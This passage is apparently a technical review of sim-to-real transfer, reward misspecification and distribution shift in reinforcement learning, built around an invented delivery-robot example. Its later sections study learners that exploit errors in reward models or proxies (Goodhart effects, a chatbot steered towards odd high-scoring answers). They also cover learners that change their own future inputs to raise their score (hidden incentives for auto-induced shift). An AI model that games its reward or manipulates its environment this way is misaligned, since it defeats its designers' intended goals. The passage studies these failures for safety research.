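TASID's key assumption is that the real environment is an "η-perturbation" of the simulator. With probability at least 1 − η, an action has its intended effect, and otherwise it has the effect of some other action available in the same state. η must be below one half, so the real robot reaches a state s′ with probability above one half when it tries an action that leads to s′ on the floor plan, and below one half when it tries an action that leads elsewhere. Since the robot chose its test actions uniformly at random, the most likely explanation for its arrival in s′ is an action that leads there on the plan. TASID also assumes, as in Mahajan and Zhang, that each observation can come from only one underlying state.

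The number of practice runs that the theory requires is of the order of

H³ |A|³ ln(|F|/δ) / (ε (1 − 2η)²)

where H is the number of steps in a run, |A| the number of actions, |F| the size of the class of models that can guess the action, ε the permitted loss of value and δ the permitted probability of failure. The number of states doesn't appear, so a larger building costs nothing extra unless the runs get longer. Unreliable actions are expensive, however. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies the requirement by 16.

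The guarantee compares TASID with the cautious policy, which does best under the worst permitted perturbation, not with the best policy in the real environment. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an artificial task called a combination lock. One path ends in a reward of 10, but most wrong actions along it lead to states with no way back to either path. The other path ends in a reward of 9.5 and also has small penalties, but a wrong action there only moves the learner onto the first path. The cautious policy takes the second path when actions can go wrong up to 10% of the time. TASID solved the longest version tested, which had ten actions and 40 steps. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, got no further than 20 steps even with a bonus for exploring. Liu and colleagues constructed the test environments to satisfy the η-perturbation assumption, so the results support the theory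 but don't show that real robots meet the assumption.

The same definition also settles what the real rewards can be. If ξ(a′ | s, a) is the probability that action a′ replaces action a, then

R_real(s, a) = Σ_a′ ξ(a′ | s, a) · R_S(s, a′)

The real reward is a weighted average of simulated rewards, so it can't be lower than the worst of them. Suppose the delivery robot's designers added an action that leads to the detour, with utility 4. The blocked street would then be a perturbation with η = 0.25, and the short route would be worth 8.5, which is its real value when measured by the simulated utility. But no weighted average of 4, 8 and 10 equals −40, so the guarantee holds only under the assumption that the simulation omits no such effects.

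### Correcting a coarse simulator with the robot's history

TASID needs a simulator that is right most of the time. Deng and colleagues start from one that can be systematically wrong because it leaves out so much, such as a simulator that models a walking robot as a moving point. Their method, ASTRA, assumes the state map is known and uses real data to correct the simulator's next state. The correction also takes the robot's history as input.

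The data consist of real trajectories with their rewards. For each recorded step from s to s′ under action a, the engineers set the simulator to φ(s), apply a, and record the simulator's next state. The correct next state is φ(s′). A recurrent neural network compresses the mapped states and actions so far into a list of numbers z, which it updates at each step. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors in predicting three things from z: the correct next simulated state, the real reward, and the next value of z. A summary is called an "approximate information state" if it can be used to predict rewards and its own next value reasonably well, hence the paper's title.

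The policy then trains in the corrected simulator and bases its actions on z. For deployment, a second network learns to compute a matching z from the full real history.

An earlier method, neural-augmented simulation, takes the simpler approach of predicting only the next state. Deng and colleagues add the other predictions because a summary that predicts the next position well may omit something the task depends on. They tested this by removing parts of the objective in a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot. The complete method succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 35% without the prediction of z, 29% without the prediction of rewards, and 27% with only the next-state prediction.

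They also tested ASTRA on a physical NAO, a small humanoid robot whose unsteady turns a simple simulator can't represent. With ASTRA, the robot reached the goal in a maze in 73% of trials, compared with 27% using the uncorrected simulator and 53% using neural-augmented simulation. When the task was kicking a ball into a goal, the success rates were 56%, 7% and 37%. The maze result is more reliable, because the success rate of neural-augmented simulation in the kicking task varied by 22 points between training runs, and each method had only three runs. The maze task needed 50 real trajectories, which Deng and colleagues turned into 200 by rotating and shifting them.

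Their explanation is that a simulated point can turn corners more tightly than a walking robot can, and that robots trained with ASTRA learn to take wider turns. The distances only partly support this. On successful trials, robots trained with ASTRA walked 12.3 metres on average, compared with 10.9 metres for those trained in the uncorrected simulator. But robots trained with neural-augmented simulation walked 12.4 metres and still failed nearly half the time, so wider turns alone can't explain ASTRA's higher success rate.

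The reward predictor can learn a utility that the simulator lacks. Suppose the delivery company scored its real trips by the full utility. The network's training data would then include −40 for every trip past the worker. Since nothing in its history reveals the worker in advance, the network would learn to predict the average for the short route, which is 1. The robot would choose the long route even though its simulator still had no worker. However, this requires someone to notice the harm and enter the −40. If the company's records contain only simulated utilities, the network learns to predict 8.5 and the robot keeps taking the short route.

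Deng and colleagues acknowledge that history may not be enough if the simulator leaves out too much. Their method also improves only the dynamics and takes the state map as given.

### Matching the structure of two models

De Blanc asks whether the map can be calculated. His agent has an old model, for which the designers wrote the utility function, and a new one. Both have finitely many states. For each action x, a matrix T^x lists the probabilities of the next state, with one column for each current state. Another matrix, A, lists the probabilities of each sensor reading, also with one column for each current state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

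The calculation looks for two probabilistic maps, φ from the new states to the old and ψ from the old states to the new (de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, though it isn't a true inverse). They should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

ψ T₀^x φ ≈ T₁^x and φ T₁^x ψ ≈ T₀^x for every action x

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ ψ ≈ A₀

In the first condition, the agent translates its new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The result should match a prediction made directly in the new model. The last two conditions require both models to predict the same sensor readings. Each error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If the true outcome is certain, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that the translated prediction gives to that outcome. The objective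 is the sum of these errors.

De Blanc's example is a corridor with four cells in the old model and five in the new. The agent can move left or right and can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. To see what the objective measures, suppose the agent moves right from cell 3, the middle cell of the new model. The map φ that de Blanc found translates this position into old cells 2 and 3, with a probability of about one half each. Moving right in the old model leads to cells 3 and 4. Translating back with his map ψ gives new cell 3 a probability of 0.14, cell 4 a probability of 0.36, and cell 5 a probability of 0.50. In the new model the agent is certain to reach cell 4, so this step contributes −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total error. If the agent tries to move right from the right end, it stays there in both models, and the error is zero.

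The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so the translated utility is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, as de Blanc thinks it intuitively should be. The goal happens to be in a cell that the sensors can identify. If it had been the third of the four old cells, the same map would have given new cell 4 a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. This might be a sensible compromise, but the calculation doesn't test whether it is what the designers wanted.

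De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models, and the computation becomes infeasible for large ones. His search started with random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different maps, so he reports the best of ten runs. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous. There may also be no good translation. He imagines an agent that has a goal about the movement of atoms and then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects.

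In the delivery robot example, what the method can detect depends on the robot's sensors. Suppose its camera can register a person, and the old model gives this reading a probability of zero in every state. The error for the trip past the worker is then infinite whatever φ is. The designers would learn from this that the old model lacks something, but they wouldn't learn the −40. If the robot has no sensor that responds to people, the trip past the worker and the trip along the empty street have the same transitions and readings. The map can then send both to "short" without any error, and both receive a utility of 10.

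### Why correct dynamics don't settle the utility

A utility function can look right in the simulator and still be wrong outside it, even if every real state has a simulated counterpart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) examines the underlying ambiguity, in which two reward functions can be equivalent under one set of transition probabilities but rank policies differently under another.

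The detour never occurs in the delivery robot's simulator, so its utility of 4 has no effect on the value of any policy there. If the designer had typed 0 instead, the training, scores and final policy would have been the same. On the real streets, the short route is worth 8.5 if the detour's utility is 4, and 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5 if it is 0. The long route is worth 8 in both cases, so the best route depends on which utility the designer chose.

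Correcting the simulator removes this ambiguity but leaves another. Suppose the engineers have set the probability of a blocked street to 0.25, so the simulated robot sometimes takes the detour. The original utilities, 10 for the short route and 4 for the detour, average 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. A second pair, 8 and 10, has the same average, since 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.5, and every policy has the same value under both pairs. If roadworks later raise the probability to 0.5, the short route has an average utility of 7 under the first pair and 9 under the second, so the best route again depends on which pair the designers wrote.

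Some changes to a utility function, such as doubling every value, never alter which policy is best, whatever the dynamics. But designers who check a utility function by watching how the trained robot behaves can't detect errors that don't affect behaviour in that simulator. They have to inspect the utilities of rare and unreachable states directly, because a change in dynamics can make those states common.

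### Testing predictions of the next state

The most direct test of a map φ uses real steps that were not used to fit the simulator. For each step from s to s′ under action a, the engineer sets the simulator to state φ(s), applies a, and compares the resulting state with φ(s′).

When outcomes are random, the engineer has to compare probabilities as well as count correct guesses. The original delivery simulator always predicts "short" after the robot chooses the short route. This is right 75% of the time, and no other single guess would do better. But the simulator gives the detour a probability of 0, when the true probability is 0.25. Scoring each trip by −ln q, where q is the probability the simulator gave to the actual outcome, reveals the error on the first blocked trip, when the score becomes infinite. It also helps to check whether the robot's history improves the predictions, as it would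 if roadworks lasted for several trips.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that better predictions of motion make a simulator more useful. In a task of picking up a can, they compared their fitted stiffness and damping with two worse settings. As the tracking error rose from 0.131 to 0.267 to 0.432, the simulator became worse at ranking policies. Three settings on one task are limited evidence, however. The maze experiment with ASTRA also showed that training for next-state accuracy alone can miss what a task needs.

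The test cannot detect effects that the simulator omits. After mapping, a trip past the worker and a trip along the empty street both end in "short", so a simulator with the right probability of a blocked street would pass with the best possible score.

### Testing whether simulated scores predict real ones

A second kind of test runs several policies in both environments and compares their scores. The usual statistic is the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. Li and colleagues point out that r can change a lot because of small, noisy differences between policies of similar quality. They therefore added the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. If R_i is the real success rate of policy i, and N the number of policies,

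MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · m_ij

where m_ij is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 10% of real trials. A simulator that swaps the first two has an MMRV of (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. One that swaps the last two has an MMRV of about 0.47, because the real success rates of those two policies differ by 70 points.

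SIMPLER reverses the usual direction of transfer by using a simulator to test policies trained on real camera images. The simulated images therefore have to resemble real ones. Li and colleagues pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated arm and copied real textures onto the objects. Alternatively, they averaged results over many versions of the scene with different lighting, backgrounds and textures. They also tried a method without a simulator, measuring how closely a policy reproduces the actions in recordings it didn't train on. The table shows the averages for six policies over three groups of tasks on one of the two robots.

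| Method of predicting real success | MMRV (lower is better) | r (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with matched images | 0.056 | 0.924 |
| Simulator with varied images | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| Error in reproducing recorded actions | 0.375 | 0.308 |

Li and colleagues also tested a prediction from the simulator on the real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base succeeded in 29.3% of trials with a realistically coloured arm and in none with the arm's original colours, while RT-1-X was less sensitive to the change. When they then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because they hadn't used those real trials to build the simulator.

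These statistics measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly, which was Li and colleagues' goal, but a ranking isn't enough for a safety assessment that requires the actual failure rate. A simulator that overstated every success rate by 30 points would still have a perfect r and an MMRV of zero. Even with the best image matching, simulated and real success rates on the drawer tasks differed by 13.6 points on average.

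### The policy that failed in simulation and succeeded in reality

A good correlation between simulated and real results for one set of policies may not hold for the next. *Sim-as-eval* (2026), an online review of such tests, describes a policy that scored 0% in simulation and 94% in reality. The figures trace back to *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), which tested six policies in SIMPLER and on a real robot arm. The policy, Open π₀, put a toy eggplant in a sink in 47 of 50 real trials (94%), but the tables in the March 2025 version of the paper give 6 successes in 50 simulated trials (12%). The 0% may come from a neighbouring row, where another policy, OpenVLA, scored 0 out of 50 on the same simulated task.

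The gap between 12% and 94% is still very large, but for safety it is worse when the simulator overestimates a policy. This happened with the same policy, Open π₀, when the task was to put the eggplant in a basket. It succeeded in 45 of 50 simulated trials but only 7 of 50 real ones, while MiniVLA succeeded in 10 simulated trials and 38 real ones. An engineer who trusted the simulator would have deployed the much worse policy. The MMRV for this task, calculated from the paper's tables, is about 0.22, four times the average that Li and colleagues reported. Zhou and colleagues conclude that SIMPLER's reliability depends on the policy, probably because each policy reacts differently to the remaining errors in the simulator.

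The problem could be larger for policies trained in the simulator used to test them. The policies in both studies learned from real recordings, so they could not have learned to exploit SIMPLER's errors. A policy trained inside the simulator could, so a high correlation among policies trained elsewhere is weak evidence about it.

Zhou and colleagues propose automating the real trials instead. In their system, AutoEval, a learned classifier decides whether each trial succeeded and a second policy puts the objects back. The results agreed closely with trials that people ran, with an r of 0.942 and an MMRV of 0.015. One arm completed about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed human help three times. AutoEval avoids the errors of a simulator, but it cannot test whether a policy would harm someone outside the arm's workspace, because a safety boundary keeps the arm inside and the system records only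 success or failure.

The choice of score can reverse the result of a correlation test. For example, suppose several delivery policies each take the short route with a different probability p. A policy's value is 8 + 2p in the simulator. On the real streets, it is 8 + 0.5p by the simulated utility and 8 − 7p by the full utility. The correlation between simulated and real values is therefore exactly 1 if the engineers score real trips by the simulated utility, and exactly −1 if they use the full utility.

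## Distribution shift caused by the learner's own policy

A robot can meet unfamiliar states even if its environment hasn't changed, because training changes its policy and the new policy takes it to different places. The delivery robot's reference policy takes the short route on 10% of trips, while its trained policy always takes it. Trips past the worker therefore rise from 1.5% of deliveries to 15%, although the streets and the worker's hours are the same. Many researchers call this a distribution shift, but they also use the term for changes unrelated to the learner, which need different remedies.

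### Outside changes, new policies and altered environments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear example of an outside change, which no policy could have prevented. A learner has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It trains on one layout, and the test then moves the bridge up or down by one cell, whatever the learner does. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. After a million training steps, Rainbow and A2C, two learning algorithms of the time, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the test. Some learners ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the run ended. Leike and colleagues give the move from a simulator to the real world as another example, and the delivery robot's blocked street is also an outside change. They suggest that the learner should either sense the lava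 and react to it, or choose the path that stays furthest from the lava in the training layout.

When the robot switches to the short route, only its policy changes, and the environment stays fixed. A learner's behaviour can also change the environment. For example, if heavy robots wore out the pavement on the short route, they would cause the roadworks that later block it.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define distributional shift more strictly. They divide each step of interaction into five mechanisms, which produce the initial state, the observation, the executed action, the next state and the reward. A distributional shift occurs only if at least one of these mechanisms changes while the policy's parameters stay the same. The change may happen between training and deployment, during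 continuing interaction, or both. By this definition, the moved bridge is a shift, but the robot's preference for the short route isn't, because that preference comes from learning alone. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, who train on a fixed set of recorded data, often call such a preference a distributional shift.

One formula that Wibowo and colleagues review contains both kinds of mismatch. It compares the probability of a trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) under policy π_c and training dynamics q with its probability under policy π and real dynamics p:

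q^{π_c}(τ) / p^π(τ) = Π_t [ q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) / p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ] · [ π_c(a_t | s_t) / π(a_t | s_t) ]

The first bracket measures the dynamics error, and the second measures the difference between the policies. Because the ratios multiply, small differences grow quickly with the length of the trajectory. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 steps makes the whole trajectory about 130 times as likely under one process as under the other.

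The strict definition helps engineers decide what to repair. They need a better simulator if a mechanism has changed, and data from the new policy if the policy is visiting new states in an unchanged environment. The definition also makes claims of robustness easier to check. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected tested a change in how observations arise or in how hardware carries out a policy. But a safety test that looked only for changed mechanisms would detect no shift if a robot became ten times as likely to drive past the worker.

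Some changes in mechanism are also hard to detect. In an example from the same paper, a robot starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored. The robot sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so it can't detect the change from its observations alone until it starts to move.

### Why errors compound over a run

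In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. The recordings contain only the states the expert visited, but once the program is in control, its own actions determine which states it reaches. A car that drifts slightly off the expert's line sees the road from an angle that may not appear in the recordings, so it is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem.

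Suppose a run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in a state that the expert would visit at step t, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the run. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. From then on, the error rate measured on the expert's states gives no information about the learner, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. There are at most T such steps, so

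J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ_t ε_t · T = T²ε

where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert's policy. T appears twice because a longer run has more opportunities for a first mistake and more steps left to suffer from it. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 0.1 for a run of ten steps and 10 for a run of 100.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some problems reach this quadratic growth. In an example it takes from Kääriäinen, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training, the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own last prediction. With an error rate of 1%, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, whereas independent errors would give one.

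A better bound is possible if ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues consider hybrid policies that follow the learner for some number of steps and the expert for the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. The probabilities of disagreement add up to Tε, so

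J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, as when a robot falls into a canal, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can still grow with the square of T.

To achieve a low error rate in the learner's own states, engineers need data from those states. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. It then runs that policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reached, adds the answers to the data, and trains the next policy on all the data so far. Let ε_N be the error of the best single policy on all the collected states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the trained policies has an error rate in its own states of at most ε_N plus a term of order 1/T. If no available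 policy can copy the expert well in the collected states, ε_N stays high however many rounds the engineers run. The proof also assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss function, which rules out most neural networks.

DAgger poses a safety problem because it needs an imperfect policy to reach the states where it makes mistakes. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds, which keeps the learner away from the worst of these states. A simulator removes the physical danger, but it supplies only simulated states. On real streets, DAgger would record more trips past the worker as the robot took the short route more often, but as with ASTRA, someone would still have to notice the harm.

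### Low error in training, high regret afterwards

A reinforcement learner in a simulator trains on the states its own policy reaches, so it doesn't depend on an expert's recordings. But its reward may still depend on data from an older policy, because developers often use a reward model, which learns to predict rewards from examples that people have judged. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) examines when a reward model that is accurate on its training examples also produces a good policy.

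Let D be the distribution of state-action pairs in the training examples, R the true reward and R̂ the model's prediction. The model has low error if

E_D[ |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ] / range(R) ≤ ε

where range(R) is the highest true reward minus the lowest. Regret measures how far a policy falls short, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues call D safe, for a chosen ε and a chosen limit L, if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a model has low error on D but the policy that is optimal for it has high regret.

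This is possible because a model with a low average error can still be very wrong about rare cases. If a state-action pair makes up one training example in a thousand, the model can be wrong there by ten times the range of rewards and still have an average error of only 1% of that range. If a bad policy's state-action pairs make up less than ε of the data, a model could assign them a reward just above the true maximum and be exactly right everywhere else. Its average error would stay within ε, but the bad policy would be optimal under the model because it would collect more than the true maximum at every step.

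If the training data include every state-action pair, a sufficiently accurate model is safe. Fluri and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · range(J_R)/range(R) · min D(s, a) · L

where range(J_R) is the difference in return between the best and worst policies. They also show that this limit can't be improved by more than a factor of √2. The problem is the term min D(s, a), the frequency of the rarest pair. With 10,000 pairs, perfectly even data and a permitted regret of 0.1, the formula requires an average error below about 0.0007% of the range of rewards. Real data are much less even, which makes the requirement stricter still.

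For a fixed ε, there may be no safe dataset. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two share a state-action pair, then the pairs used by at least one of them make up no more than ε of the data. With an error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues think that chatbots may meet this condition, because a chatbot could give a harmful answer in so many styles. Their example is an answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training examples look like that, so a reward model could score such answers highly with almost no effect on its measured error, and training would then steer the chatbot towards them.

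They also examine regularisation, which subtracts a penalty from the reward, for instance when the policy moves away from a reference policy. If the data cover every state-action pair and the error is small enough, the new policy will have lower regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy wasn't already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. But the data are still unsafe if the worst policy's state-action pairs make up a small enough share of them, although the penalty lowers the share at which this happens.

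All these results concern the worst reward model that fits the data, and Fluri and colleagues don't estimate how likely training is to produce it. They describe their findings as weak evidence that current alignment techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use, which seems fair. Neural networks often do better than worst-case theory predicts, but policy training tends to exploit whatever the reward model overrates, just as it exploits errors in a simulator's physics. The robot's hand-written simulated utility has the same weakness. It is wrong by only 0.75 points on average on the reference policy's deliveries, but policy training can still exploit whatever it overrates.

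### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) explains why training on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, can at first improve performance on the true reward and later worsen it.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. The policy's value, V(π), is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between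 the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true value also rises until the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. Moving along the face still raises the proxy value but may lower the true value.

The delivery robot example shows this if the robot has a third option, staying at the depot. The possible policies then form a triangle with the corners "stay", "long" and "short". These options have simulated utilities of 0, 8 and 10, and average full utilities of 0, 8 and 1 on the real streets. Suppose that training starts from equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the simulated value fastest (the numbers are again calculated for the invented example).

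| Stage of training | Stay | Long | Short | Simulated value | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| The robot stops staying at the depot | 0 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

At first, the robot spends less time at the depot and uses both routes more, which raises both the simulated value and the full value. Once it never stays at the depot, it can raise the simulated value only by replacing long trips with short ones, which lowers the full value. In the original example, with only two routes, the full value falls from the start because the robot has no depot time to cut.

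Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such drops are in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and processes with random transitions. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, used one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of experiments, the true value began to fall at some point during optimisation. This percentage depends on how they chose the environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for practical systems. Their theory predicts that drops become less likely as the angle between the true and proxy rewards shrinks, and more likely as optimisation continues.

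They propose stopping training before the true value can fall, which requires an upper limit on the angle. Given the correct angle of about 64 degrees, this rule would stop training at the middle row of the table. That avoids the drop in true value from 4.1 to 1, but always taking the long route would have been worth 8.

Critics of this account object that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within e of the true utility everywhere, the option that scores best on the proxy is at most 2e worse than the truly best one, for the same reason that the value-loss bound contains a factor of 2. Such a proxy does little damage when e is small. The familiar failures come from proxies that stop tracking the true utility when behaviour changes. In one well-known story, British officials in India paid for dead snakes and people began to farm them. The number of dead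 snakes may have been a good measure while people were catching wild ones, but it was useless once there were farms. On this view, a theory that assumes a limit on the angle leaves out the difficult cases.

The angle between two reward functions counts all state-action pairs equally, however rarely a policy reaches them. Two reward functions can therefore agree almost perfectly on everything the current policy does and still be far apart by this measure. The snake bounty was never close to the officials' goal by this measure, and only seemed close while nobody farmed snakes. The theory is therefore useful mainly to developers who can estimate the angle and keep improving the estimate during training. This is a serious restriction, because measuring the angle requires information about states that no policy has visited yet, and that information is missing in an error-regret mismatch.

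### Limits on how far the policy may move

If a proxy is reliable only near the reference policy, an obvious precaution is to keep the new policy close to it. Developers of language models often do this by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. For outcomes x with probability P₀(x) under the reference policy and P(x) under the new one, it is

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ_x P(x) ln( P(x)/P₀(x) )

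A standard argument from probability theory shows how this limits the damage. Let X be the proxy's error, meaning the proxy's score for an outcome minus its true utility. Choose a positive number λ, let M(λ) be the average of e^{λX} under the reference policy, and define a third distribution Q(x) = P₀(x) e^{λX(x)} / M(λ), which gives extra weight to outcomes that the proxy overrates. A KL divergence is never negative, so

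0 ≤ KL(P‖Q) = KL(P‖P₀) − λ E_P[X] + ln M(λ)

and therefore

E_P[X] ≤ ( KL(P‖P₀) + ln M(λ) ) / λ

The bound is informative only if M(λ) is finite for some positive λ, which is what "light-tailed" means here. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference policy, the best choice of λ gives a simple result:

increase in average error ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(P‖P₀))

A small divergence then guarantees a small increase in error. If errors stay within a fixed range, the same formula holds with σ equal to half that range, or 25 for the delivery robot. If the robot took the short route on 15% of trips instead of 10%, the KL divergence would be about 0.012 and the bound 3.9 points, while average error would rise by 0.4 points. For the fully trained policy, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the bound is 54 points. This exceeds the largest possible error, so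 the formula gives no useful limit for a policy change this large.

The guarantee fails completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are too common for M(λ) to be finite. Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of an error above t is 1/t², for every t above 1. A new policy could behave like the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise produce an outcome with an error above one million, which has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or about 0.028, but the average error rises by about 2,000. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence would allow an increase of no more than 0.24. Raising the one-million threshold and producing such outcomes less often can make the average error arbitrarily large while the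 divergence shrinks towards zero.

Some researchers use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy score rises without limit but the true utility is no better than under the reference policy. This happens, for example, if errors are heavy-tailed, true utility is light-tailed and the two are independent, because the highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from error. Independence is unrealistic, however, and if both quantities have heavy tails, the true utility could take almost any value. The calculation therefore shows that a KL limit guarantees nothing in such cases, but it doesn't show that training will end badly. Catastrophic Goodhart also requires a policy that can find the extreme outcomes, which is easier for a program that can write any text than for a robot with two routes.

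The same reasoning applies to harm. A policy can stay very close to the reference policy by this measure while becoming slightly more likely to cause a disaster, and if the possible disasters are bad enough, that slight increase dominates the average harm.

### When the learner changes its environment

Unlike in the cases so far, a robot's actions can also change how the environment responds to later ones. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that can do its daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers all later rewards. If each day of running lowered them by 2%, a robot that always ran would have a lower total reward by day 25 than one that always walked. An engineer who blamed the decline on outside causes would still choose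 running every day, because with equally worn motors, running always earns more than walking on that day.

Chandak and colleagues call changes from outside "passive", changes caused by the learner's past actions "active", and a combination "hybrid". In their model, the next day's environment depends on the present one and on everything the robot did in it:

Pr(M_{i+1} = m′ | M_i = m, H_i = h)

where M_i is the environment on day i and H_i is the record of that day's observations, actions and rewards. If the change is passive, h makes no difference.

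When an agent's own actions change its environment, old data can become misleading. If a robot has mostly been running, its records will show that walking has become less rewarding too, and extending that trend would underestimate how well the robot would do if it walked from now on. Chandak and colleagues correct for this by weighting past days differently. A day counts for more if the policy being evaluated would probably have acted as the robot did both on that day and on the day before, because the previous day's actions affected the motors. The method requires that the environment always responds to behaviour in the same way, and that a policy's current performance is enough to predict how that performance will change. It also needs some variety in the records, since a robot that had only ever run would have left no information about walking.

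Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that one could treat the whole sequence of days as a single long run in a larger process. If the state includes motor wear, running leads to states with worn motors, and the environment's rules never change. The problem is still difficult because the robot can't return to the first day and try again. Simulators usually reset to the same starting state after every run, so they will miss this kind of damage unless the designers carry the wear over from one run to the next.

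Designers want a robot to protect its motors, but they don't always want a learner to influence the future. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news service whose score depends on predicting what readers will click. The service can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its readership until the clicks are easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a change can be good, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. It becomes a problem when designers rely on a learner not to exploit its influence and the training method gives it a way to do so.

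Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score, and revealed if the learner would tend to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed. A common way to hide incentives to change the future is to train the learner only on its immediate reward, with a discount factor of zero.

They tested whether this works with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous action.

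| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A learner that optimizes only its immediate reward should therefore defect, which counts as passing the test. A learner that cooperates has learned to benefit from changing its own future state. In a similar test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round.

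Learners trained by ordinary methods almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed both tests, and more frequent replacement made failure more common. The reward function and the environment had not changed. Each learner still adjusted itself to its immediate reward, but selection favoured learners whose earlier actions had put them in a good position.

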